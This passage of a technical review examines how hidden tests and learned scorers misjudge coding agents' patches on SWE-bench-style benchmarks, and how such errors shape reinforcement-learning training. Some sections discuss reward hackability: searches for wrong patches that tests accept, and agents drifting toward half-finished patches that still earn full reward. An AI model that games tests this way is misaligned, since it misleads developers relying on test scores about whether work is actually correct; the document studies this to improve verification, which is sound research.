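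The models were also tested on four other benchmarks. The last row of the table shows the results of training with a deliberately poor scorer, trained on only 5,000 trajectories.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Learned score only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
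| Poor learned score only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 issues, about one standard error if the two scores were independent. The gain is more convincing because the combined reward also ranks first on the other four benchmarks, beating tests only by 1.5 to 2.5 points. But all five results compare the same trained models, and a second training run with the same reward might have scored a point or two higher or lower. The results are therefore good evidence that the model trained with the combined reward is better, but weaker evidence that the reward made it better.

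The poor scorer did a lot of damage when it was the only reward. No run combined it with tests, so the experiment does not show whether tests can protect the model from a bad scorer or whether developers need a good scorer before combining the two.

### What adding the scores cannot do

The hidden tests for `parse_size` pass A and B and fail C and D. With the same learned scores as before, the rewards and the resulting advantages are:

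| Patch | Correct? | Hidden tests | Combined reward | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, learned score only | Advantage, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Pass | 1.81 | +1.0 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| B | No | Pass | 1.74 | +1.0 | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| C | Yes | Fail | 0.77 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| D | No | Fail | 0.90 | −1.0 | +1.6 | −0.9 |

The learned score alone would push the model hard towards the useless patch D. The combined reward corrects this, the scorer's worst mistake, by pushing the model away from D. It also slightly favours A over B, which the tests alone can't do.

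But a patch that passes gets at least 1, and a finished patch that fails never gets more than 1. The learned score can therefore grade attempts with the same test result, but it can't rank a finished patch that fails above one that passes. B stays far ahead of C however accurately the scorer judges them. In selection, by contrast, the top-$n$ step lets the scorer remove a patch that passes every test.

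The combined reward also ranks D above C, and pushes the model away from the correct patch slightly more strongly than the tests alone would. No other weighting of the two scores would fix this, because C and D have the same test result and D has the higher learned score.

When every finished attempt in a group fails, or every one passes, the tests give them all the same score, and subtracting the group's average leaves only differences in the learned score. If C and D were the whole group, their advantages would be −1 and +1, just as they would be without tests. The learned score therefore supplies its extra signal in groups where the tests cannot correct it. Leaving out the hardest tasks, as Shum and colleagues did, reduces the number of groups where every attempt fails.

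Even with the penalty, an unfinished attempt can still rank above a finished one that failed. For example, an unfinished attempt with a learned score of 0.9 gets 0.4, which beats a failed attempt with a score of 0.3. This ranking could be reasonable if the unfinished attempt was close to a solution, but it depends entirely on the learned scorer.

### When the two complement each other

Combining verifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose that each accepts a fraction of the wrong patches, $f_T$ for the tests and $f_S$ for the scorer, and that a wrong patch gets through only if both accept it. The share that gets through is

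$$f_T f_S + \rho\sqrt{f_T(1-f_T)\,f_S(1-f_S)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their decisions on wrong patches. If each accepts 20% of the wrong patches and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% get through both. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 12%. If they accept exactly the same wrong patches, it is 20%, and the second verifier adds nothing.

In the selection experiment by Jain and colleagues, the two verifiers made mistakes for different reasons. The testing agent learned from Claude's examples of test writing, with little filtering by results, while the scorer learned from trajectories labelled by hidden tests. Bugs in the generated tests don't affect the scorer, and the tests ignore the confident closing messages that might sway it. The large gain from combining the verifiers fits this explanation, although Jain and colleagues did not measure how often both failed on the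 same patches. Part of the gain doesn't depend on this difference, since any scorer that beats guessing will help to break ties in the test results.

The case for combining the two is weaker for the training reward. SWE-RM learned from hidden-test results in several collections, including SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, and the reward's hidden tests come from those same two. If SWE-RM has learned from such tests to score patches like B highly, the reward gives B nearly two points, and neither the tests nor SWE-RM can expose the mistake.

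Shum and colleagues mention only fail-to-pass tests, both for the test result in the reward and for the scorer's labels, so both halves of the reward may miss a patch that breaks existing behaviour. The project's existing tests catch this kind of damage, and they provided the largest part of the gain in the selection experiment.

A scorer that doesn't learn from test results is more likely to catch what the tests miss. The rubrics of Raghavendra and colleagues are one example. In an issue from the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure with a small inset plot caused a crash. One patch avoided the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero. It passed the hidden tests but misplaced the inset in the saved figure. The patch failed a rubric item that required the inset to keep its position and size.

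The rubrics also make mistakes. Another item on the same list requires the patch to set a particular attribute before a particular call, which would penalise a correct fix that works differently. In a sample of 100 issues, the researchers asked GPT-5 whether the rubric items failed by patches that passed the hidden tests but had low rubric scores were useful. It judged 54% of them useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case, and 46% redundant, too strict or otherwise unhelpful. With nearly half of the objections judged unhelpful, a low rubric score justifies re-examining a passing patch but not failing it automatically.

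## How often tests and correctness come apart

Hidden tests supply most of the rewards and nearly all of the scores in the experiments described so far, so any error in the tests carries over into those results. Several teams have audited the tests and reported error rates from about 1% to more than 50%. The rates differ mainly because the teams counted different things.

### Wrong patches that pass

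Many wrong patches pass because no test tries the input that would expose them. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The task is to change how Django starts a database program and to pass the password in an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the developers' patch converts the password to text first. The hidden test only tries a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion pass, though they would fail on a password stored as a number. It is debatable whether these patches are wrong, because the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords.

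Other wrong patches break neighbouring code. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found a patch that changed how Django encodes session data, so that the encoding no longer matched the existing decoding function. A developer-written test in another file catches this error, but SWE-bench doesn't run that file.

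A patch can also remove useful behavior along with the symptom. In the mathematics library SymPy, creating a point with real coordinates sometimes raised an error about imaginary ones. One agent's patch disabled the check in the mode where this happened, which stopped the false error but also let SymPy accept points that had imaginary coordinates.

Incomplete fixes, like patch B in the `parse_size` example, solve only part of the reported problem. A scikit-learn user reported that a clustering method crashed when a certain setting was a fraction between 0 and 1. An agent corrected some of the faulty lines but missed others, so some fractions still caused an error. *Veritas* (2026) checked whether tests catch incomplete fixes on DeepSWE, a benchmark with handwritten tests for each task. The researchers removed one block of changes from the reference patch and reran the tests. The shortened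 patch still passed on 36 of 106 tasks. If some of the removed blocks only tidied the code, the share of tasks where the tests accept an incomplete fix is lower.

The scoring program can also misread test output. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an earlier audit called UTBoost corrected the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, and this correction alone changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified.

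### Correct patches that fail

The false rejections in earlier examples came from function names and exact wording that the agent couldn't know. Arbitrary design choices can also cause false rejections. Someone who adds decimal support to `parse_size` has to decide whether `'1.5 B'` should round down, round up or raise an error, since a size can't include half a byte. The issue doesn't specify which, and all three are defensible, but a hidden test can accept only the developer's choice.

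Some tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. One pull request for the documentation tool Sphinx closed three issues, but the benchmark gives the agent only one of them. An agent that solves that issue perfectly can still fail the tests for the other two.

Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, looked for mismatches of this kind in all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They read each issue and pull request with the surrounding discussion, and found a mismatch in 68 tasks (13.6%). A task could have more than one problem:

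| Problem | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The developers' change was itself faulty or incomplete | 30 |
| The change did more than the issue asked | 22 |
| Later discussion added to the issue or redefined it | 18 |
| The change completed or repaired an earlier fix | 3 |
| The tests expect exact text missing from the issue | 1 |

The 13.6% is not a false-rejection rate. If the developers' own fix was faulty, its tests may require the faulty behaviour and reject a correct patch, or they may check only part of the problem and accept an incorrect one. A change that completes an earlier fix may not cause any wrong verdicts. Its main effect is to make the task easier, because part of the solution is already in the code.

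The count of one exact-text case, an error message in the astronomy library Astropy, also looks low. Zhang and colleagues checked each assertion in SWE-Gym's tests, wrote alternative fixes and ran them. They reported false rejections in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, although their two auditing models disagreed on 128 of these. SWE-Gym did not have the human screening that SWE-bench Verified had, which could explain some of the gap, but reading discussions is also a poor way to find tests that are too strict about wording.

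The mismatches seem to affect scores. Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 published agents had solved, 14 (41.2%) had a mismatch, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Without the 68 tasks, the agents' scores rise by 2.77 points on average and 84 of the 131 change rank, mostly by one or two places. Wang, Xu and He caution that the correlation doesn't prove the mismatches made the tasks unsolvable.

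### What tests seldom measure

A patch can meet every requirement in the issue and still be a poor contribution. It may copy a function instead of reusing it, break the project's conventions, or take a minute to do something that used to take a second. Hidden tests rarely detect these problems, unless the code is slow enough to hit a time limit. Missed security flaws are more serious. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that a patch meant to fix a vulnerability can pass the existing tests without fixing it.

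METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with whether a maintainer would merge the change, which is the standard open-source projects use. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest to review 296 patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote these patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all merged years before. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

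The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks scores 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were still 24.2 percentage points below test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

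The adjustment is less certain than that standard error suggests, because METR treated the 68% as exact. That figure is based on 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and the model in the example could score from 42% to 62%. The unadjusted gap is even larger, at 34.9 points, so the direction of the result isn't in doubt.

It is harder to tell how much of the gap is due to incorrect patches. The maintainers gave three kinds of reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Only patches rejected for the first two reasons are false acceptances in the sense used here. The mix of reasons also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more passing patches with a functional fault than its predecessor, while the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. METR adds that the models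 had no chance to revise their patches after review, as a human developer normally would. The rejected patches might have needed only small changes.

### Counting wrong patches

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated early on that only 5% to 10% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, citing two safeguards: maintainers had merged every reference patch, and three annotators had checked every task. Neither safeguard does much to stop tests from accepting incorrect patches. When maintainers merge a patch, they vet that patch but not the tests' ability to reject others. *RoboBugBench* (2026) reports that the annotators' screening measured only whether tests reject valid patches.

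Wang, Pradel and Liu studied 877 passing patches by three agents that had resolved between 53% and 62% of SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's test files, not just those that SWE-bench runs. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) broke something that the reference patch didn't. This is the most reliable figure in any of the audits, because the projects' developers wrote the tests and the researchers excluded tests that were unstable or only checked formatting. It is a minimum, since a project's own tests have gaps too.

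To investigate those gaps, they compared each agent's patch with the reference patch by having GPT-4o mini write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. They found such a test for 260 patches (29.6%). A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51, usually because there was no clear requirement.

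From these figures they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by about six points. The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. The same calculation gives about 31% if every undecided patch is wrong:

$$\frac{23 + 260 \times \frac{22}{77}}{877} \approx 11\% \qquad \frac{23 + 260 \times \frac{22+51}{77}}{877} \approx 31\%$$

The 23 patches failed the developers' tests but not the generated tests. Neither figure includes wrong patches among the 594 that passed both checks, which nobody examined.

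Yu and colleagues used a larger sample of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They had GPT-5 write extra tests in two rounds. In the first, the new tests targeted lines of code that the reference patch affects but no existing test had run. In the second, GPT-5 wrote subtly wrong versions of the reference patch, then wrote tests to catch the versions that passed the existing tests.

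The extra tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.78%). On 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one patch that had passed now failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which dropped it to fifth place, and agents lost 14.56 points on average. On 150 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, the average loss was 16.46 points, so a hard benchmark doesn't necessarily have strict tests.

Yu and colleagues describe all 2,184 patches as incorrect, but they examined only 100 of them by hand. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes and the rest to smaller errors such as wrong types. They assigned all 100 to an error category, so they either found no false rejections in this sample or weren't looking for any.

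Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested whether a determined search can find any wrong patch that a task's tests accept. He used a language model to search for such patches on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. To check each passing patch, he ran it and the reference patch on the same 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results. On 11 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference patch.

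The first version of the paper, from June 2026, gave 28.5% for SWE-bench Verified and at least 25.0% for R2E-Gym, and other papers still quote these figures. Rajan lowered them after finding that on three of the 14 Verified tasks first counted, no patch except the reference fix had passed. The current figure for R2E-Gym is between two and four of 16 usable tasks, and 16 tasks are too few to say much about the whole collection. The 49 Verified tasks all come from Astropy and Django, so they aren't a random sample.

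The choice of model affected the rate more than any of this. With the same tests, the rate was 22.4% when Claude Sonnet 4 did the search and averaged 57.8% over three runs with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. As Rajan points out, such a rate depends on both the tests and the model doing the search. It will probably rise again with the next model.

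Rajan also checked patches that agents had written during routine production of training data. These are more relevant to training because developers had already used them as examples of success. He ran 873 patches from SWE-smith's published trajectories, excluding any identical to the reference fix, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the fix on an input described in the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the differences and judged 60 patches wrong (6.9%), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. With a second model's review, the range for wrong patches is 6.4% to 10.5%. The same procedure found 26 wrong patches among 485 (5.4%) in R2E-Gym's training data. One of them set a cookie for every subdomain of a website even when that option was off.

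Models from a single family judged these patches, and no person labelled any of them. Still, for someone building a training set, the error rate of 5% to 10% in accepted examples is more useful than the 57.8% figure, which reflects what a search can find rather than what agents usually do.

### When stricter tests reject correct patches

The obvious remedy for false acceptance is to add tests, but this can only make false rejection worse. Let $C$ again be the correct patches for a task and $T$ the patches that pass its tests, and let $S$ be the patches that pass some additional tests. A patch now has to be in both $T$ and $S$, so

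$$(T \cap S) \setminus C \;\subseteq\; T \setminus C \qquad \text{and} \qquad C \setminus (T \cap S) \;\supseteq\; C \setminus T$$

Adding tests can reduce the false acceptances on the left but not the false rejections on the right, which may increase. A test that `parse_size('1.5 GB')` works removes patch B without rejecting any correct patch. A test that the result is an integer type rather than a decimal type might also remove patch A, though the issue asks for neither. Accepting patch C requires loosening an existing test.

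Yu and colleagues took two precautions against added tests that require behaviour specific to the reference patch. They had a model look for added tests that were too closely modelled on the patch and rewrite them. They also had three models vote on which altered versions of the patch were still correct, and loosened any test that rejected a version voted correct. When they inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand, they still found 53 tasks whose added tests required behaviour specific to the reference patch.

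Yu and colleagues found faulty added tests in 53 of 500 tasks and corrected them before calculating the main results. They call this 10.6% a false-negative rate, which is misleading. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that it is the share of tasks with a faulty added test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Yu and colleagues did not measure the share of correct patches rejected, which could be higher or lower.

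When the 53 tasks with corrected tests are excluded from their results, the number of rejected patches falls from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total, and the average loss falls from 14.56 to 11.22 points. About a tenth of the tasks account for 23% of the rejections, even after the corrections. The original tests for these tasks may have been unusually weak, or some corrected tests may still reject good patches, so using the lower figure is more cautious.

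The number of patches rejected depends heavily on who adds the tests. UTBoost's additional tests rejected 105 of 11,041 patches, about 1%, while those of Yu and colleagues rejected nearly 20% of the same patches. UTBoost surely missed many errors, but nobody has shown that the other 2,079 patches rejected by Yu and colleagues' tests are all incorrect.

Other studies suggest that a fair number of such rejections are mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that an extended set of tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of these apparent false acceptances were wrong. In Rajan's check of the SWE-smith data, just over a third (60) of the 169 patches that differed from the reference on a described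 input were wrong. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier errs by accepting wrong patches or by rejecting correct ones depends on what it checks and who wrote it. Developers' tests let wrong patches through, while tests that models write to repair them often reject correct patches. Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, and 61.9% of those tests failed on the reference patch. Running the reference patch identifies these tests so they can be discarded, but a test that passes this check may still reject another correct fix. Jain and colleagues also found toxic tests among generated tests, which accept wrong patches and reject correct ones.

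Filtering out wrong patches can do more harm than good if the filter also discards correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites a comparison of filters across ten older repair tools. Without a filter, the tools' first choice was correct in 176 cases. A filter that discards patches whose effect on the running program looks suspicious reduced this to 127 because it threw out many correct patches. A better filter increased the number from 176 to 185.

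### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The audits differ in what they count, what they divide it by and how they decide that a patch is wrong:

| Audit | What it counts | Out of | Standard of correctness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Passing patches that break other tests | 877 patches | Developers' tests | 7.8% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Passing patches that behave differently | 877 patches | Reference patch | 29.6% |
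| Yu and colleagues | Passing patches that fail added tests | 11,041 patches | Model-written tests | 19.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | Tasks with at least one such patch | 500 tasks | Model-written tests | 50.2% |
| Rajan | Tasks where a search finds a differing patch that passes | 49 tasks | Reference patch | 22.4% or 57.8% |
| Rajan | Wrong patches in SWE-smith's training data | 873 patches | Reference patch, then a model's judgement | 6.9% |
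| Wang, Xu and He | Tasks whose issue and change don't match | 500 tasks | Human reading | 13.6% |
| METR | Gap between test score and adjusted merge rate | 95 tasks | Maintainers' decisions | 24.2 points |

The share of tasks whose tests can accept a wrong patch is a poor guide to how often tests misjudge patches. If 30 agents attempt a task and one submits a wrong patch that passes, the whole task counts as flawed, though the other 29 verdicts may be right. On DeepSWE, *Veritas* found that 36 of 106 tasks (34%) accept a reference patch with a piece missing. Rajan searched for wrong patches that pass and found them for nine of 112 tasks (8%). When he had models review 1,344 passing patches that agents had submitted, the models judged 12 wrong (0.9%). All three figures could be accurate, because the tests have gaps but agents seldom submit wrong patches that slip through them.

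Even the rate for patches depends on the agent as well as the tests. Suppose that an agent's patches are correct on a share $q$ of tasks, and that the tests accept a share $a$ of wrong patches and reject a share $r$ of correct ones. Then the share of passing patches that are wrong is

$$\frac{a(1-q)}{a(1-q) + (1-r)\,q}$$

Suppose the tests accept 10% of wrong patches ($a$) and reject 10% of correct ones ($r$). If a weak agent solves 20% of tasks correctly, 31% of its passing patches are wrong. If a strong agent solves 70%, less than 5% are. The weak agent's pass rate is 26%, which is higher than its true success rate, while the strong agent's is 66%, which is lower. So the share of passing patches that are wrong, measured on 2024 agents, can't be carried over to 2026 agents, even if the tests haven't changed. In practice $a$ will change too, since a strong agent's mistakes are likely to be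 subtler and harder for tests to catch.

An older count in *SWE-Bench+* (2024) fits this pattern. For a GPT-4-based agent that resolved 22.4% of SWE-bench Verified, 12.5% of the passing patches were incorrect and a further 9.8% were incomplete. The total, 22.3%, is about twice the 11% that Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated for agents with much higher scores. The two studies judged correctness differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

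*Patch correctness in automated program repair* covers 33 studies and audits and does not combine their rates, for much the same reasons. It adds that many of the studies share the same few benchmarks, so agreement between two of them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

### What would fix the true rate

A convincing estimate would require reviewing both the passing and failing patches that current agents submit for a random sample of tasks. Nearly all the work on agents' own patches has examined passing ones. METR's maintainers reviewed failing patches for only 27 issues and found a valid patch for one of them (3.7%). With a sample this small, the true share could be as high as about 19%. This result is compatible with the many false rejections that Zhang and colleagues found, because they investigated whether any correct patch could fail, while METR checked whether the agents' failing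 patches were good.

If about 10% of passing patches are wrong, the sample would need about 860 patches to measure that rate to within two percentage points. It would need more if several patches belong to the same task, because their errors tend to be correlated. Running the project's full test suite and comparing each patch with the reference would find many of the errors with little effort. But reviewers would also have to read some of the patches that neither check flagged, or the estimate would leave out errors that both checks miss.

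The reviewers should know the project and judge each patch against the issue without knowing its test result. METR told its maintainers that the patches had passed, which may have made them more lenient. For each patch they call wrong, the reviewers should provide an input on which it fails and cite the requirement it violates. For each false rejection, they should identify the assertion that caused it. They should judge style and readability separately, so that an ugly but working patch doesn't count as a false acceptance.

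Reviewers will still disagree about some patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches by older repair tools. Each patch received five judgements, and all five agreed for only 118 patches (62%). Many issues can be read in more than one way, and more testing can't settle what the user meant. The disputed patches should therefore stay in a separate category, with the error rate given as a range, unless the person who reported the issue or the project's maintainers can say what behaviour they wanted.

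## Which tasks to admit to a training set

Auditing a training set means examining thousands of tasks and discarding many of them, which is worthwhile only if wrong rewards harm the agent. In theory, they may not do much harm, because reinforcement learning averages over many attempts, so it can tolerate many wrong rewards if the errors are random.

### How much random error training can absorb

Suppose that the tests reject each correct patch with probability $r$ and accept each wrong one with probability $a$, as if by a fresh roll of the dice for every attempt. A correct patch then earns $1 - r$ on average and a wrong patch earns $a$, so the expected reward gap is

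$$(1 - r) - a = 1 - r - a$$

With $r = 0.20$ and $a = 0.25$, correct patches receive an average reward of 0.80 and wrong ones 0.25, a gap of 0.55. Perfect tests would give a gap of 1.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this gap, which statisticians call Youden's index, does to GRPO. Let $p$ be the share of the model's attempts at a task that are wrong. The average advantage of a correct attempt then exceeds that of a wrong one by

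$$\frac{1 - r - a}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} \qquad \text{where} \qquad q = (1-r)(1-p) + a\,p$$

Here $q$ is the share of attempts that pass, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of the attempts are wrong, the difference is about 1.1 with the error rates above and 2 with perfect tests. Training therefore still pushes the model towards correct patches, but about half as strongly as it would with perfect tests.

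In this model, the share of wrong attempts shrinks towards zero whenever the gap is positive, so random errors that leave the gap positive change how fast the language model learns but not the final result. If the gap is zero, the language model learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong attempts come to dominate. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards. Its accuracy rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative.

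Late in training, false rejections do more harm than false acceptances. If the tests never reject a correct patch, the share of wrong attempts eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time, even if the tests accept some wrong patches. With any false rejections, it falls only in proportion to $1/t$. When nearly all attempts are correct, rewards barely vary within a group that has no false rejections, so GRPO magnifies the rare failure. False rejections keep the variation high, which removes this magnification.

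If real errors behaved like this, developers could simply train for longer or adjust the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives corrections from the two error rates.

### Errors that repeat

Tests give the same patch the same result every time. In the invented `parse_size` task, patch C always fails and patch B always passes. A false-rejection rate of 0.20 across a collection may therefore mean that the tests accept every correct patch in four out of five tasks and reject every correct patch in the rest. More attempts at those remaining tasks won't reduce the error.

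The rates for a task also depend on which patches the agent tends to write. Suppose that before training, 10% of its attempts look like A, 20% like B, 40% like C and 30% like D. Half of the attempts are correct, but four fifths of those fail the tests, so $r$ is 0.8. Two fifths of the wrong attempts pass, so $a$ is 0.4. The gap for this task is −0.2, so training on it favours wrong patches, even if the gap for the whole collection is 0.55.

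Training then shifts the mix toward A and B, which always pass, and away from C and D. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of attempt earn the same reward, the kind most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. If that holds here, the agent ends up writing the half-finished patch B every time and getting a perfect training score. Nothing in this task would counteract that, though other tasks in the collection presumably would.

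In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied repeating verifier errors in controlled arithmetic experiments, where they could choose the error pattern and still know the true answer. False rejections mainly delayed learning. False acceptances could make learning level off early or collapse, depending on which wrong answers the verifier accepted. Neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index predicted well which of these would happen. The experiments don't show how often real tests contain the harmful patterns, and Egashira and colleagues say code generation still needs to be tested.

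### An audit of SWE-Gym, one assertion at a time

Zhang and colleagues provide the most careful evidence on real tests. They audited the 2,265 usable tasks in SWE-Gym by having both Claude and GPT models check whether each assertion in the fail-to-pass tests might reject a correct patch. A requirement that the agent could infer from the repository, such as a naming convention, did not count as a flaw.

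For each assertion that either family flagged, coding agents from both families wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference patch in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected such a fix and the family that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the families disagreed or were unsure, each family also reviewed the other's fix and the two debated the result. This cleared 171 of those tasks.

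Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions were judged, 1,091 (55%) had tests that reject a correct fix. In about half of these, the tests require behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact wording and arbitrary design choices are each a factor in about a fifth.

Running the alternative fix proves that it fails the tests, but a model judges whether the fix is reasonable. Two of the researchers therefore labelled a sample of assertions without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed that 33 of 45 flagged assertions checked something the issue and repository left open, and each found at most three such cases among 30 unflagged ones. The 55% may therefore be somewhat high.

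The audit also looked for false acceptances by examining a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's passing patches on tasks that had survived the first stage. Of 1,854 distinct patches, 484 (26.1%) were judged wrong. A patch counted as wrong only if both families called it incorrect and a script showed that it broke behaviour which the old code and the reference patch both got right. The true share could be higher, because this rule misses incomplete fixes such as patch B and another 37.3% of the patches remained undetermined. It could also be lower, because the two human reviewers disputed some of the 15 "wrong" verdicts they checked: one agreed with only 10 and the other with 12.

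The 26.1% is a share of passing patches, so it is not the rate $a$ in the formula above. This share is well above the 5% to 10% that Rajan found in published training data, perhaps because a small model wrote the patches.

### Why dropping unsolved tasks removes the wrong errors

Developers often use a filter that needs far fewer resources. They let the model attempt each task several times and drop the tasks it never solves, assuming that these are too hard or broken, which is largely right. In a sample of 512 original SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the tasks their model never solved in eight attempts had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The human labels that Wang, Xu and He gave to SWE-Gym's tasks show the same contrast (61% against 21%), so it doesn't depend on the auditing models.

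The filter does little for learning all the same, because a task that no attempt passes has no mixed groups and so teaches the model nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues counted the mixed groups in three training runs on the original tasks:

| | Never solved before training | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 77 | 435 |
| Tasks whose tests reject correct fixes | 57 | 85 |
| Mixed groups from those flawed tasks | 21 | 461 |

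The runs produced 2,365 mixed groups. The 57 flawed tasks in the first column supplied under 1% of them, and the 85 in the second supplied 19.5%. Dropping every never-solved task would remove 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups that come from flawed tasks.

The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves are more dangerous because some attempts happen to meet the hidden requirement, as patch A does when its error message matches. Zhang and colleagues checked how often the flaw itself decided the reward by disabling the flagged assertions in 20 of these tasks and rerunning the failed attempts. Of 515 failed attempts, 153 (30%) now passed, and 26 of 49 mixed groups contained at least one of them. So in about half of the mixed groups, training had pushed the model away from an attempt that failed only because of a disputed assertion. In the other groups, the tests may have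 had valid grounds for passing some attempts and failing others.

A task the model has never solved can still teach it the wrong behaviour once an attempt passes. One issue from the cloud-simulation library moto is a request to return long lists of accounts in pages. A hidden test also requires this for lists of organisational units, which the issue doesn't mention. Of 40 training attempts, 30 fulfilled the request but received no reward. Only one attempt also changed the function that lists organisational units, and it alone was rewarded. The task's only group with both passing and failing attempts therefore taught the model to go beyond the request.

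A pass-rate filter is still useful for saving computing time. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without a rule that retires a task after three groups in a row fail completely. Average scores were 53.2% with the rule and 53.9% without it, a difference within the usual variation between runs.

### What auditing adds to training

Zhang and colleagues went on to test whether cleaner rewards produce a better agent. They removed tasks with unfair tests or repaired their descriptions, which left 1,087 tasks that they published as SWE-Gym-Verified. They then trained the Qwen model on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set:

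| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

Training on the audited tasks beat training on the originals by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. The design rules out task difficulty as an easy explanation, since both sets contain 77 never-solved and 435 sometimes-solved tasks, and the starting model solved 49.8% of attempts on the audited set and 48.3% on the original one. The originals were also a fairly strong baseline, because the researchers had already excluded duplicates, vague issues and pull requests known to be defective.

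With only three runs per training set, the audited set's advantage is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain. Averaged over the two benchmarks, every audited run gained more than every original run, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the training set made no difference. A rough 95% interval for the average advantage runs from just above zero to five points.

The pass-rate filter made the set easier and produced the highest share of mixed groups (70.8%, against 65.9% for the audited tasks), but it brought no clear gain over the original tasks. The average gain was 0.9 points and would have been 2.3 without one poor run, so filtering may still have a small benefit. The results do show that a higher share of mixed groups is not enough to ensure a clear gain.

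The benefit of auditing appeared late in training, so a short trial could easily have missed it. On 100 separate tasks used to choose when to stop training, agents trained on the original and audited sets had similar scores through step 40. By step 80, the agent trained on the original tasks had fallen to 48.0% from a peak of 52.5% at step 30, while the agent trained on the audited tasks ended at 53.0%.

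It is unclear which part of the audit helped. The audited set has fewer misleading mixed groups, but its 77 never-solved tasks are also better, because a correct fix can pass them. Those tasks supplied 6.9% of its mixed groups, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had repaired descriptions, so the experiment mostly measures the effect of replacing flawed tasks with sound ones.

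### A larger audit that also looks for loose tests

Liu and colleagues, a team led by the data company Snowflake, audited 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, another collection of tasks from GitHub. Of these, 17,861 passed the standard check. The others most often failed because the reference patch didn't pass its own tests.

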